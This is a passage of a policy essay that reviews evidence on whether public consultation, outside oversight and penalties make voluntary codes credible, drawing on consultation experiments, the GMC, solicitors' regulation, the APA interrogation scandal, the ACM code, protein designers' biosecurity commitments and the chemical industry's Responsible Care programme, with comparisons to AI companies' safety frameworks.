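People dislike domination by business more than domination by cause groups because of what they believe about business. In Britain and the United States, Rasmussen and Reher asked respondents how rich each type of group was and how well it represented society. Respondents who saw business and cause groups as about equal on both counts barely cared which dominated. Those who thought business was far richer, or far less representative, rated a business-dominated hearing 0.8 to 1.0 points below one dominated by cause groups. People would presumably be just as suspicious of a few very wealthy AI companies agreeing on terms that suit them, and perhaps more so, because in the study's scenarios a parliament still made the decision.

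### Adding and removing outsiders at climate talks

Countries often include campaigners, scientists or business associations in their delegations to United Nations climate conferences. In *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, Bernauer and Gampfer (2013) asked whether including them makes ordinary people think better of the talks. They recruited American and Indian participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

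*More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer 2013) describes three experiments. When participants chose a five-member delegation, most divided the places roughly evenly between government and outside organisations. Telling them first that talks should be transparent and representative, or that talks should be effective, made no difference compared with telling them nothing. Participants apparently wanted outside organisations included, but not necessarily for the reasons political theorists give.

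Next, some participants saw a delegation of officials only, while others saw one that also included an environmentalist, a scientist and a business representative. The two groups rated the talks almost equally on transparency, representation and likely effectiveness. In the last experiment, participants again rated one of these delegations, but then learned that its membership would change the following year. Ratings fell sharply when the non-officials were going to be removed and rose substantially when non-officials were going to be added.

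The tiny difference in the middle experiment looks inconsistent with the Belgian results, but I think there is a simple way to reconcile them.

People seem to react to an exclusion once somebody points it out. Beyers and Arras told their readers who had been left out, but someone who sees only a list of officials may not notice who is missing. The final experiment may also exaggerate the effect, because participants rated the same talks twice, with one change in between, and could probably guess what the researchers were interested in.

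If the result is real, it creates an awkward incentive not to consult outsiders at all, because a company that starts and then stops would lose more approval than one that never started.

Bernauer, Gampfer and colleagues (2017), in *Could More Civil Society Involvement Increase Public Support for Climate Policy-Making?*, ran a similar experiment with 932 people in China. Including outside organisations improved ratings of transparency by 14% and of representation by 24%, but participants again did not welcome business associations. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that few such organisations in China are independent of the government, so participants gave credit for including groups that may have had little freedom to object. Rasmussen and Reher mention a later study of air pollution talks, with British and German participants, in which environmental groups seemed to raise legitimacy and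 business groups to lower it, but neither effect was statistically significant.

### Carbon storage, where acceptance of the decision did rise

The best evidence that consultation can affect acceptance of a decision comes from three experiments with students at Leiden University in the Netherlands. *Origins and consequences of public trust* (Terwel, 2009) reports the experiments, which Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2010) later published as an article. The students read about a board advising the government on whether to capture carbon dioxide and store it underground, then rated the board and its advice on seven-point scales.

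In the first experiment, with 40 students, the board had heard from either both environmental and industrial organisations or neither. Acceptance of its advice averaged 5.62 when it had heard from both and 4.61 when it had heard from neither. It made no difference whether the board recommended or opposed carbon storage, and accounting for the students' own opinions of the technology did not change the result.

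The second experiment, with 80 students, tested whether hearing one side would be enough. Acceptance was 5.54 when the board heard both environmentalists and industry, 4.59 when it heard only environmentalists and 4.54 when it heard only industry. Acceptance was about the same in the two one-sided cases, even though the Dutch public tends to trust environmental groups more on this subject. Rasmussen and Reher did find a small difference between the two kinds of imbalance, but 80 students are too few to detect a difference of that size.

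Terwel proposes that people who cannot judge a technical decision decide whether to trust the decision-maker from how it behaved. He asked the students about trust before they learned what the board had advised, so liking the advice could not have influenced their answers. This avoids one of the problems with the indirect effect in Belgium. Trust in the board also statistically accounted for part of the effect of consultation on acceptance.

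In the last experiment, with 83 students, the effect of surveying the public depended on how much the students knew about the technology. The board now heard both types of organisation in every version, and in some versions it also surveyed a sample of the Dutch population. Half the students first read a text about carbon storage, and the others read an unrelated text about the Dutch climate. Among those who had read about carbon storage, acceptance was 5.67 with the public survey and 4.68 without it. The others, who knew almost nothing about the issue, accepted the advice about equally either way, at 5.25 with the survey and 5.20 without it.

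Several things could explain why these students' acceptance changed and the Belgians' did not. Terwel asked how far the students would accept and respect the board's advice, which a person can do even when she thinks the advice is mistaken, while Beyers and Arras asked whether the ban was good, fair and acceptable. The students probably also had weaker opinions about carbon storage than the Belgians had about plastic packaging, so the procedure could influence them more easily. Experiments this small also tend to overstate any effects they find. The difference in the questions probably matters a good deal, but these two sets of results are not enough to tell how much.

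AI safety thresholds are probably more like carbon storage than food packaging in this respect. Few people can judge whether a company's test for dangerous biological knowledge is good enough, so they may well use consultation to judge whether the company deserves trust. If so, consultation would persuade people most when they are least able to check whether that trust is justified.

Terwel's account has some support outside the laboratory. CATO2 (2012), a Dutch research programme on carbon storage, reported a survey about a proposed storage project at Barendrecht. Local people's mostly negative attitudes reflected worries about safety, but also a belief that the process was unfair and a lack of trust in the authorities and the project's backers. Such a survey cannot establish whether the safety worries came before or after the other views. Residents who feared a leak may have judged the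 process harshly because of that fear.

### What participants and the wider public think

Participants in the experiments read about other people's consultations. For *Does stakeholder involvement foster democratic legitimacy in international organizations?*, Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2015) instead surveyed stakeholder organisations that had themselves been involved to varying degrees in the work of international bodies. Greater involvement did not make these organisations see the bodies as more democratically legitimate.

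This study was not an experiment, and organisations that seek more involvement may be more critical to begin with, which could hide a benefit of involvement. The finding still deserves some weight, because an organisation that has spent months at meetings knows whether anyone changed the text, and a newspaper reader usually does not. If consultation impresses outsiders but not participants, one possible reason is that participants have seen how little influence they had.

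*The social legitimacy of international organisations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2014) used two large international opinion surveys to examine confidence in the United Nations. It found little support for the idea that confidence depends on how well the organisation represents people's interests. Confidence depended more on how well people thought the United Nations performed and on their confidence in political institutions generally. Most citizens probably know very little about whom the United Nations consults, so these findings do not contradict experiments that give participants this information. They do suggest that the experimental effects may be hard to find in ordinary life, where people have many other things to pay attention to.

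Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, found that both performance and procedure affect how legitimate people consider international bodies. A wider range of institutional qualities mattered for economic bodies than for security bodies and especially climate bodies. Many consultation experiments are about climate policy, so their results may not apply well to other subjects, including AI.

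### From public authorities to AI companies

All these studies concern public bodies: a European agency, national parliaments, government delegations, a government's advisory board and international organisations. Most people grant such bodies some right to decide before any consultation begins. An AI company has no comparable right to decide how much risk strangers should bear. Consultation might therefore raise public acceptance more for a company, which has no election or statute to give it authority, but the effect might also be smaller, because people may dismiss the consultation as public relations. The distrust of business in these experiments makes a smaller effect a serious possibility, which none of them tested.

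The experiments also do not test whether a rule is strict enough. Beyers and Arras kept the ban identical in every version of their article, so the higher ratings for versions with a mixed committee cannot reflect a better ban. This shows that consultation can raise approval of a rule without changing it. Beyers and Arras, like MacCoun, warn that this could leave people open to manipulation.

The researchers also did not measure whether promises were kept. The closest evidence comes from the Belgian company leaders, who worked in industries that such a ban would affect, but they said how acceptable they found the rule, not whether they would obey it. Terwel's students said how far they would respect the board's advice, but their answers had no consequences for them. To learn whether consultation improves compliance, researchers would have to compare what companies do under codes they wrote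 with outsiders and under codes they wrote alone.

Opinion polls on whether people trust AI companies to regulate themselves measure the public's initial view of the companies. They cannot show what consultation would add unless they vary it. A "no" is also ambiguous, because the respondent may be answering any of the three questions that "credible" covers.

Pollsters would learn more by telling a random half of respondents that an AI company wrote its safety framework alone, and the other half that independent critics had argued over the draft. They would then ask separately whether the company will keep its promises, whether those promises go far enough, and whether the company should be the one to decide. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of about five percentage points would be distinguishable from chance. Telling a third group that the company heard the critics and changed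 nothing would show whether the public can tell a real consultation from one for show.

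## How professional bodies write and enforce their codes

The experiments on consultation ended before anyone had to obey a rule. Professional bodies have enforced codes for more than a century, and some can end a member's career. One is the General Medical Council (GMC), which has regulated British doctors since 1858. Its code is hardly voluntary for an individual doctor, who cannot practise in the United Kingdom without the GMC's licence. But for most of the GMC's history, doctors chose most of the people who wrote the rules, so it faced the same suspicion that AI companies now face.

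### How the GMC writes its standards

The current edition of the GMC's main code, *Good medical practice*, took effect on January 30, 2024, after almost three years of work. The GMC's *How we developed the updated professional standards* (2023) describes that work in detail.

GMC staff began in March 2021 by collecting evidence from public inquiries, past enquiries about the old code and research on what patients want. They set up an advisory forum of twelve outside experts, chaired by a professor of healthcare law, which could criticise the work but not make decisions. They also asked more than 60 organisations what needed changing, and 40 replied. They then published a full draft, on which anyone could comment between April and July 2022.

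The consultation received about 4,700 responses. Healthcare professionals sent 3,241 through their own survey, and patients and other members of the public sent 1,028, about 22% of the total, through another. To offset the self-selection that Beyers and Arras warned of, the staff also collected opinions at more than 200 events and paid an agency to hold focus groups and interviews with patients. The 159 patients in the first round included homeless people, refugees and others who seldom respond to public consultations.

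The GMC published its reasons for several decisions, so outsiders can partly judge whether the comments mattered. The draft had changed a summary of doctors' duties from "you must" to "I will". Most respondents seemed to like this, but some objected that a regulator should not make statements on doctors' behalf. The GMC changed it back, giving more weight to the argument than to the number of replies. It kept a disputed new duty to treat patients with kindness, but added that kindness does not mean agreeing to every request. It also rewrote its explanation of when a breach puts a doctor's registration at risk, because some readers had taken the draft to mean that the GMC would punish smaller faults.

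These are mostly changes of wording. One reason may be that the organisations consulted in 2021 had already asked for modest changes, so the draft contained few surprises. The GMC's tests for a new duty also restricted what the public could add. A duty had to concern individual professionals and not their employers, a doctor had to be able to show that she met it, and a serious or persistent breach had to call her registration into question. These tests make the code easier to enforce, but they leave out some causes of harm. Many respondents said doctors lacked the time and staff to do what the draft required, which a rule for individual doctors cannot fix.

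Doctors also still distrusted the GMC after the consultation. HCSA (2022), a union of hospital doctors, opposed any new grey areas in the code because vague duties could lead to malicious or discriminatory complaints. It said that British-trained doctors from ethnic minorities were 50% more likely than white doctors to receive a sanction or warning. The GMC heard similar fears from many others. These doctors could comment on the text, but they were worried about the people who would apply it, so better drafting was unlikely to reassure them.

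### From a complaint to a sanction

A complaint about a doctor can come from a patient, a colleague, an employer or the police. It then goes through up to five stages:

1. GMC staff decide whether the complaint, if true, could mean that the doctor is unfit to practise. They close most cases here or after a few quick enquiries.
2. If it could, investigators collect records, witness statements and expert opinions. A tribunal can restrict or suspend the doctor in the meantime if patients may be in danger.
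3. Two case examiners, one a doctor and one a lay person, read the file. They can close the case, issue a warning, agree restrictions with the doctor or send the case to a full hearing.
4. A tribunal, which must include at least one doctor and one lay member, decides what happened on the balance of probabilities and whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired. If it is, the tribunal can impose conditions, suspend the doctor for up to a year or strike the doctor off the register.
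5. The doctor can appeal to the courts against a sanction. The GMC can appeal if it thinks the tribunal was too lenient.

Few complaints reach a hearing. In 2025 case examiners sent 184 cases to a tribunal, according to Mondaq's *Press Round Up* (2026), although the number of concerns the GMC assessed rose by 25% that year. About 90% of tribunal cases involved criminal convictions or misconduct, such as dishonesty or sexual misconduct, and poor clinical work was much rarer. That may be because the GMC can settle many clinical cases earlier by agreeing restrictions, but patients can also recognise an insult much more easily than a wrong diagnosis. The GMC mostly relies on other people to report concerns, so its enforcement is strongest where outsiders can see the breach.

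The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) supervises the GMC and the other healthcare regulators. It reviews their performance against published standards and can ask a court to overturn a tribunal decision that does too little to protect the public. The GMC can also challenge tribunal decisions about doctors that it considers too lenient.

The government wants to change this supervision. The GMC can revise *Good medical practice* by itself, but changes to its procedural rules need approval from the Privy Council, a body through which ministers give formal consent. Smyth (2026), the responsible minister, proposed in March to remove that requirement so that the GMC could act faster. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026) also proposed letting the PSA demand documents from the GMC, with help from the High Court if necessary,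 and making the GMC publish its plans for involving the public.

This would replace some approval in advance with more scrutiny afterwards. The Royal College of Physicians objected that the change would weaken control of the GMC and asked for a legal duty to consult the medical royal colleges. Such a duty would bring in expertise but do little for patients, because the colleges are doctors' organisations. In December 2026 DHSC opened a second consultation, *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework*, on the oversight of decisions about doctors' fitness to practise. It runs until February 11, 2027.

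### What the Shipman Inquiry changed

Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, killed about 250 of his patients before the police arrested him in 1998. In 1976, after a court convicted him of forging prescriptions for a painkiller he was addicted to, the GMC had sent him a warning letter and let him go on practising.

The judge Janet Smith led a public inquiry into the murders and examined the GMC in its fifth report, *Safeguarding Patients* (2004). She concluded that it had too often put fairness to doctors ahead of the protection of patients. The year before, the GMC had cut its council from 104 members to 35 and raised the share of lay members from about a quarter to 40%. Smith thought this reform was not enough, because doctors still elected 19 of the 35. Members elected by doctors have a reason to consider how their decisions will look to doctors.

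She recommended that elected doctors should lose their majority and that a separate body should judge the cases that the GMC investigated. The government accepted most of the first recommendation and went further. Since 2009 every council member has been appointed, and half are lay. Parliament created an independent adjudicator in 2008, but ministers abandoned it before it had heard a case. In 2012 the GMC instead set up a tribunal service that it pays for but that runs its hearings separately.

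Lay members were once a minority on the governing body who could comment but be outvoted. They now hold half the seats, enough to block a rule that suits only doctors, and they also take part in individual cases.

It is harder to say how much safer the change in membership made patients, because the GMC also lowered its standard of proof from criminal to civil in 2008 and began regular checks on every licensed doctor in 2012. The change gave the GMC more standing to judge doctors, but a lay majority probably would not have caught Shipman, who certified many of his victims' deaths himself and built up stocks of lethal drugs. Smith devoted separate reports to the weak controls on death certification and on such drugs.

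Appointment also lets whoever controls it influence the council, a weakness that election did not have. The government plans to replace the council with a smaller unified board of executives and outside members. The nurses' regulator, the NMC, noted that the March 2026 consultation left out the rules on how people would join or be removed from that board. Those rules are among the most important in the reform for anyone worried about capture.

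### Why solicitors separated representation from regulation

The British Medical Association, which argues for doctors' pay and interests, has long been separate from the body that regulates them. In England and Wales, the Law Society lobbied for solicitors, the lawyers who deal directly with most clients, but also wrote their rules and handled complaints about them. Clients complained for years that it was slow and took the solicitor's side, and in 2006 a government-appointed commissioner fined it over its plans for dealing with complaints.

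In 2003 the government asked David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the regulation of lawyers. His report of December 2004 identified a conflict of interest in the Law Society, which both regulated and represented solicitors. Even honest staff could not remove this conflict. When a rule would protect clients but cost solicitors money, a body with both jobs has to decide which group to favour, and clients have no reason to assume that it chose them. The arrangement also hurt solicitors, because the Law Society could not argue for them wholeheartedly while claiming to be neutral.

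Clementi considered transferring regulation from the profession to a new public authority. But lawyers know which duties other lawyers neglect, and people who sue the government need lawyers whom the government cannot punish. He therefore recommended that professional bodies keep responsibility for regulation but separate it from their work representing members, with a new board to supervise them.

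Parliament adopted most of this in the Legal Services Act 2007. The Law Society still represents solicitors. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which has its own board, writes and enforces the rules, and an independent tribunal hears the most serious cases. An ombudsman handles clients' complaints about poor service. The Legal Services Board, which must have a lay majority, supervises the regulators and can act against any that perform badly.

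Separation gives clients a better reason to believe a regulator is trying to protect them, but it doesn't make the regulator competent. In October 2023 the Solicitors Regulation Authority shut down Axiom Ince, a law firm from which more than £60 million of clients' money had disappeared. The Legal Services Board commissioned an outside review, which concluded in 2024 that the authority had missed chances to act earlier. The supervision Clementi recommended did at least produce a public account of the failure, which the old Law Society would have had little reason to commission about itself.

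### The psychologists and the interrogators

The American Psychological Association (APA) promotes psychology and psychologists' careers, and it also writes their ethics code. It can expel members but cannot take away their licences, which American states control. Its code still matters to non-members because many state licensing boards use it as their own standard.

In 2004 and 2005, journalists reported that psychologists were advising interrogators at the American military's prison camp for terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay. Some psychologists thought this broke the profession's duty to do no harm, while others thought a psychologist in the room could keep an interrogation safe and legal. The president of the American Psychological Association (APA) appointed a task force on psychological ethics and national security to settle what its ethics code allowed.

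The task force had nine voting members and a non-voting chair. Six of the nine worked for the military or intelligence agencies or had close ties to them, and some had served in the chain of command for the operations in question. The task force agreed on a report during a single weekend meeting in June 2005. About a week later, the APA's board adopted the report under an emergency procedure, without waiting for the larger council that normally decides policy. The published version did not list the members.

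The task force concluded that psychologists could ethically advise on interrogations for national security purposes. It told psychologists not to take part in torture or cruel treatment, but it largely left the definitions of those terms to American law, which the government's lawyers were then reading very narrowly. By contrast, in 2006 both the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association told their members not to take part directly in interrogations.

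Critics inside the APA attacked the task force almost at once, and one of its members resigned in protest. In 2008 opponents forced a vote of the whole membership, and 59% of voters chose to keep psychologists out of places where detainees were held in violation of international law, unless the psychologists worked for the detainees or for an independent organisation. The APA's leaders accepted the result but did little to apply it.

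In late 2014, after a book by the journalist James Risen accused the APA of helping the government to justify harsh interrogations, the board hired David Hoffman, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His 500-plus-page report of July 2015 draws heavily on internal emails. Hoffman concluded that the APA's ethics director and other officials had secretly coordinated with Defense Department officials over the task force's membership and text. He found that they wanted loose guidelines that would restrict the department no more than its own rules already did. He thought their main motive was to please a large employer of psychologists. One senior APA official who took part in the meeting was married to a military psychologist who had worked at Guantánamo. Hoffman also found that the ethics office had handled complaints against psychologists in a way that protected them. He did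 not find that the officials had known about the CIA's programme of abusive interrogations, though he thought they had avoided asking.

Several of the people he criticised denied this, argued that he had misread the military's rules, and sued him and the APA for defamation.

The APA responded within days. Its ethics director left and three other senior officials announced their departures. In August 2015 the council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations, and it adopted the United Nations' definition of cruel treatment in place of the American government's. The APA also set up a commission to review how it handled ethics. By the end of that year the military had withdrawn psychologists from much of their work with detainees at Guantánamo, citing the new policy. Although the APA had no power over the armed forces, its policy changed what they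 did, probably because military psychologists need licences like other psychologists.

Narrow consultation clearly made the bad outcome more likely. If the board had published a draft and taken comments for three months, it would have heard the objections that members raised afterwards. The 2008 vote suggests that most of the members who cared enough to vote would have wanted a stricter rule, and the other medical bodies show that a profession could reach one in about the same time.

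But two things suggest that the concealed interests did more harm. First, everyone interested in the dispute knew by 2006 that most of the task force had military ties, which brought years of criticism but little change. The resignations and the near-unanimous vote came within weeks of the evidence that officials had arranged the result in private. Second, the 2008 vote was about as broad a consultation as an association can hold, yet officials who disagreed with it left it largely unenforced for seven years.

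Wider consultation would have helped only if the officials had been willing to listen, and their dealings with the Defense Department gave them a reason not to. If they had disclosed those dealings in 2005, members could have discounted the report immediately or insisted on a new task force. The effects of the officials' conflict of interest and of the rushed, narrow consultation are difficult to separate completely, since people with something to hide also have a reason to keep a group small and hurried. Haste and one-sided membership are useful warning signs for outsiders who cannot read the emails, even when they do little damage themselves.

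### Open comment without much enforcement

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing researchers and professionals, did much of what the APA had failed to do. Its code of ethics dated from 1992, before most people had used the web. A task force spent about two years writing a new one, asking members and the public to comment on each draft before it wrote the next. In June 2018 the ACM's council adopted the new code, which asks members to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems.

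Several rounds of consultation are better than one because commenters can see how the drafters handled their earlier objections. A critic who finds the same loophole in the second draft knows that the drafters either missed the point or rejected it, and can press them to say which.

The ACM's ethics committee can investigate a complaint, and the association can expel a member or bar them from its conferences and publications. But programmers don't need a licence and most never join the ACM, so expulsion does little harm to an engineer at a software company. The loss on detection in the earlier formula is therefore usually too small to matter.

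A code without penalties could still work by changing what people think is right. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short descriptions of ethical problems at work and told some of them to consider the ACM code. Those participants made much the same choices as the others, so the code had no measurable effect on their decisions despite its unusually open drafting process. Reading a code once before answering a survey is a weak treatment, and years of teaching and discussion might do more, but this is one of the few direct tests of a voluntary code on the people it is meant for.

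### The protein designers' commitments

Scientists now use AI to design new proteins for vaccines and medicines, and the same methods might help someone design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. On October 25, 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a one-day summit in Seattle to discuss this. GeekWire (2024) quoted an organiser who called the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA the "explicit model".

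The summit's guests were mostly specialists. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, they included protein researchers, companies, charities and government agencies that pay for such research, and experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and emergency preparedness. The White House's science office also sent a representative. Ten people, including an ethicist and several policy and biosecurity specialists, then wrote the text. Responsible Biodesign's *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), which contains the final version, names them and describes conversations during and after the summit, but mentions no open call for comments.

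Only researchers who were actively developing such AI tools could sign, though anyone else could join a separate list of supporters. More than 100 scientists had signed when the organisers released the text on March 8, 2024, and 186 had done so by April 2025. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, which makes the best-known AI system for predicting protein shapes, eventually signed, but their signatures did not commit the company.

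Some of the ten commitments are much easier for an outsider to check than others. The most concrete is to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Suppliers are a useful checkpoint because a designed protein is only information until somebody makes it, and most laboratories start by ordering DNA that encodes it. An outsider could verify this commitment from a laboratory's invoices. It may also encourage suppliers who want the signatories' business to screen orders.

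The scientists also promised to test their own software for meaningful risks before releasing it, and to limit access if they could not remove those risks. This promise is closer to an AI company's safety framework, but it has no threshold, and the researcher who wants to publish decides what counts as meaningful. They also committed to report worrying research, meet regularly to review the risks, and revise the text as the field changes. Each signatory is to carry out the commitments "in ways that are appropriate for them", so a scientist could do very little and still claim to have kept her word.

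GeekWire reported that the organisers did not plan to enforce the commitments. They hoped that research funders and scientific journals would help put them into practice. That is a reasonable plan, because scientists depend on both for their careers, and it has a precedent. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* recounts that the Asilomar scientists' statement served as the blueprint for the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA. Laboratories that wanted NIH money had to follow those guidelines.

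In *AI and biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) made the main case that such promises cannot stand alone. Two of them had signed the statement as supporters, and the group called it a crucial first step. But they pointed out that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary agreements to protect people in medical experiments or to contain live Ebola virus in the laboratory, and argued that it is odd to rely on them here. They gave three reasons to expect voluntary testing to fall short: scientists are under pressure to publish quickly, developers of biological models often know little about biosecurity, and there is no agreed way to test for the risks.

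None of these reasons requires bad faith, since a signatory can intend to test a model and still test it badly or in a hurry. Asking more scientists to comment on the commitments would not have helped much with the first problem, though more biosecurity experts might have helped with the other two.

Bloomfield and colleagues also described a case in which others could undo one group's restraint. The developers of Evo, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, then published the model's weights, as academics usually do. Within weeks, other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were harmless, but the developers could not have stopped someone from using dangerous ones.

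They proposed that governments test a narrow class of models before release and restrict them if necessary. The class would include models trained on very large amounts of biological data with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and smaller models trained on especially sensitive data, such as data linking a virus's genes to its ability to spread. The rules would not apply to most academic work. They conceded that existing models probably could not help much in making a pandemic virus, and that broad controls on AI research would do more harm than good.

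A law aimed at a future danger may use the wrong threshold and be slow to change. Bloomfield and colleagues would address this by letting regulators adjust the definition within limits. In 2024 no country legally required all suppliers to screen DNA orders, and a skilled person can assemble a virus from short pieces of DNA made without a suspicious order. These gaps weaken the argument, which opponents of the law could make, that screening is enough because a design does no harm on a computer. The commitments are probably most useful for the risks that their signatories create, since a rival laboratory that has not signed can still release the kind of model that a signatory held back.

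## What monitoring and penalties do in industry codes

Few outsiders helped write the protein designers' commitments, and the commitments had no penalties, so if they fail it will be hard to tell which omission caused the failure. Some older industries allow a better comparison. American chemical companies, for instance, had a code for about fifteen years without outside auditors and then added them. The law required the companies to report their pollution throughout both periods.

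### A code with outside advisers and no inspectors

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms shared the bad reputation of careless ones. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations regulated their members only in industries that people distrusted or thought unsafe.

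The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, introduced Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), explain that these committed a company to little. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but gave no amount, so a firm could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less office paper. Each firm set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result with its chief executive's signature. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. Competition law also limits how far rival firms may punish one another, which makes it harder for any trade association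 to enforce a code.

Industry executives led the drafting, but they involved outsiders more than most trade associations do. A national panel of outside advisers commented on the codes. Companies also set up community advisory panels, where local residents met plant managers to discuss the plant. Lynn and Chess (1994), in *Community advisory panels within the chemical industry*, counted more than 200 panels, and SourceWatch's *Community Advisory Panels* gives a later figure of about 375. Peter Sandman, a consultant who helped persuade the association to adopt the programme, said it would build credibility partly by "sharing control with critics and neighbors".

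The outsiders had little control in practice. The association chose the national panel's agenda and speakers, plant managers led its tours, and the panel had no research budget of its own. In *Responsible Care® in the Community*, Sandman (2002) wrote that the public did not seem especially reassured after all this effort. One explanation he considered was that the consultation had been half-hearted or worse.

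### Pollution among members and non-members

King and Lenox tested the programme using data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories above a certain size must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

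King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of phosgene is far more dangerous than a pound of methanol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and type of product, and recorded how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so plenty of companies could truthfully say that they had joined Responsible Care and cut their pollution. But non-members had speeded up more. After 1989 their yearly rate of improvement rose by about 10.8 percentage points. The estimated change for members was 9.1 points smaller:

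10.8 − 9.1 = 1.7 percentage points

When King and Lenox instead compared each firm's performance before and after it joined or left, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during those years, so this test rested on little data. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not help than that it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

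Membership could plausibly make a company less careful. Outsiders who cannot judge a firm's pollution may accept membership as a sign of good behaviour, and after an accident the firm can cite the code as proof that it followed accepted practice. This smoke screen, as King and Lenox call it, works only while outsiders cannot see what members do.

Comparisons like these can mislead because the firms that join may differ from those that do not. If dirty firms join because they need the good name, members will pollute more than non-members even when the programme has no effect. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addresses this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but have no other connection with pollution at the plant in question. For firms with several plants, it uses the circumstances of the firm's other plants.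 If regulators in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, following the code will cost Dow less, so it has more reason to join. The New Jersey rule does not itself clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. For firms with a single plant, the paper uses other predictors, such as whether the firm belonged to the association before the programme existed.

Their final results, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent non-member plant. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. However, in an earlier draft with fewer plants, they could not distinguish the average effect from zero, and even the most favourable end of their range was a reduction of only 2%. The method would also mislead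 if a company that learned a cleaner process at one plant then used it at its others, although they found no sign of this in their statistical tests. There is therefore good evidence that the early programme failed to cut pollution, but weaker evidence that it increased pollution.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an association official responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying that a modern management system had since replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme included outside verification. This reply was fair, because King and Lenox's data ended in 1996 and they could not test whether outside checks would work better. He also mentioned the recognition Responsible Care had received at a United Nations summit, but that is not evidence about pollution.

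### Accidents, and the arrival of auditors

Members did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but they found one with both methods, at a time when nobody outside the industry checked compliance.

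A company's own interests probably explain much of the contrast with pollution. An explosion can wreck the company's plant and injure its staff, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Keeping a safety promise therefore helps the company avoid losses of its own, which lowers the net cost of compliance in the earlier formula for the incentive to comply. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, also suggest that firms may follow safety rules out of self-interest. They found no reliable benefit for members between 1995 and 2010, which may mean that other firms had caught up.

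The association introduced checks slowly. From 1996, teams from other chemical companies reviewed a member's management systems, but they did not look for breaches of regulations. In a farewell message, the Public Advisory Panel, the national group of outside advisers, took credit for convincing the industry to accept these reviews. If that is right, consultation led to stronger monitoring, although it took seven years. Sheldon Rampton reported that the panel later sensed the association was losing enthusiasm for it, and that the association disbanded it. In 1998 a campaign group telephoned member plants to ask for information they were supposed to share, and only a quarter were willing and able to give it.

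In 2002 the association approved certification by independent auditors. Members had to obtain it from 2005 onwards and renew it every three years.

Third-party audits made no measurable difference in two studies of chemical companies. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared association members with other chemical companies at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on their frequency or severity. These averages could hide a small improvement, but neither study found a large one.

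The auditors may have had too little to enforce. They certify a management system, meaning a company's procedures for setting goals and reviewing its progress, and a company can have excellent procedures with modest goals. The law had also come to require most of what the code did. According to Quality Digest, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond what regulations required in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. An auditor who confirms that a company does what the law already requires will not change much. The audits that AI companies have promised could also change little if auditors check only that a company followed its own procedure.

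Canada's chemical association gave outsiders a larger part in checking, with verification teams that traditionally included a local resident and a public advocate as well as industry specialists. In February 2026 the association agreed to make the American model its members' only route to certification, according to Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026). The studies of certification cover only American plants, so they don't show whether residents on an inspection team achieve more than hired auditors.

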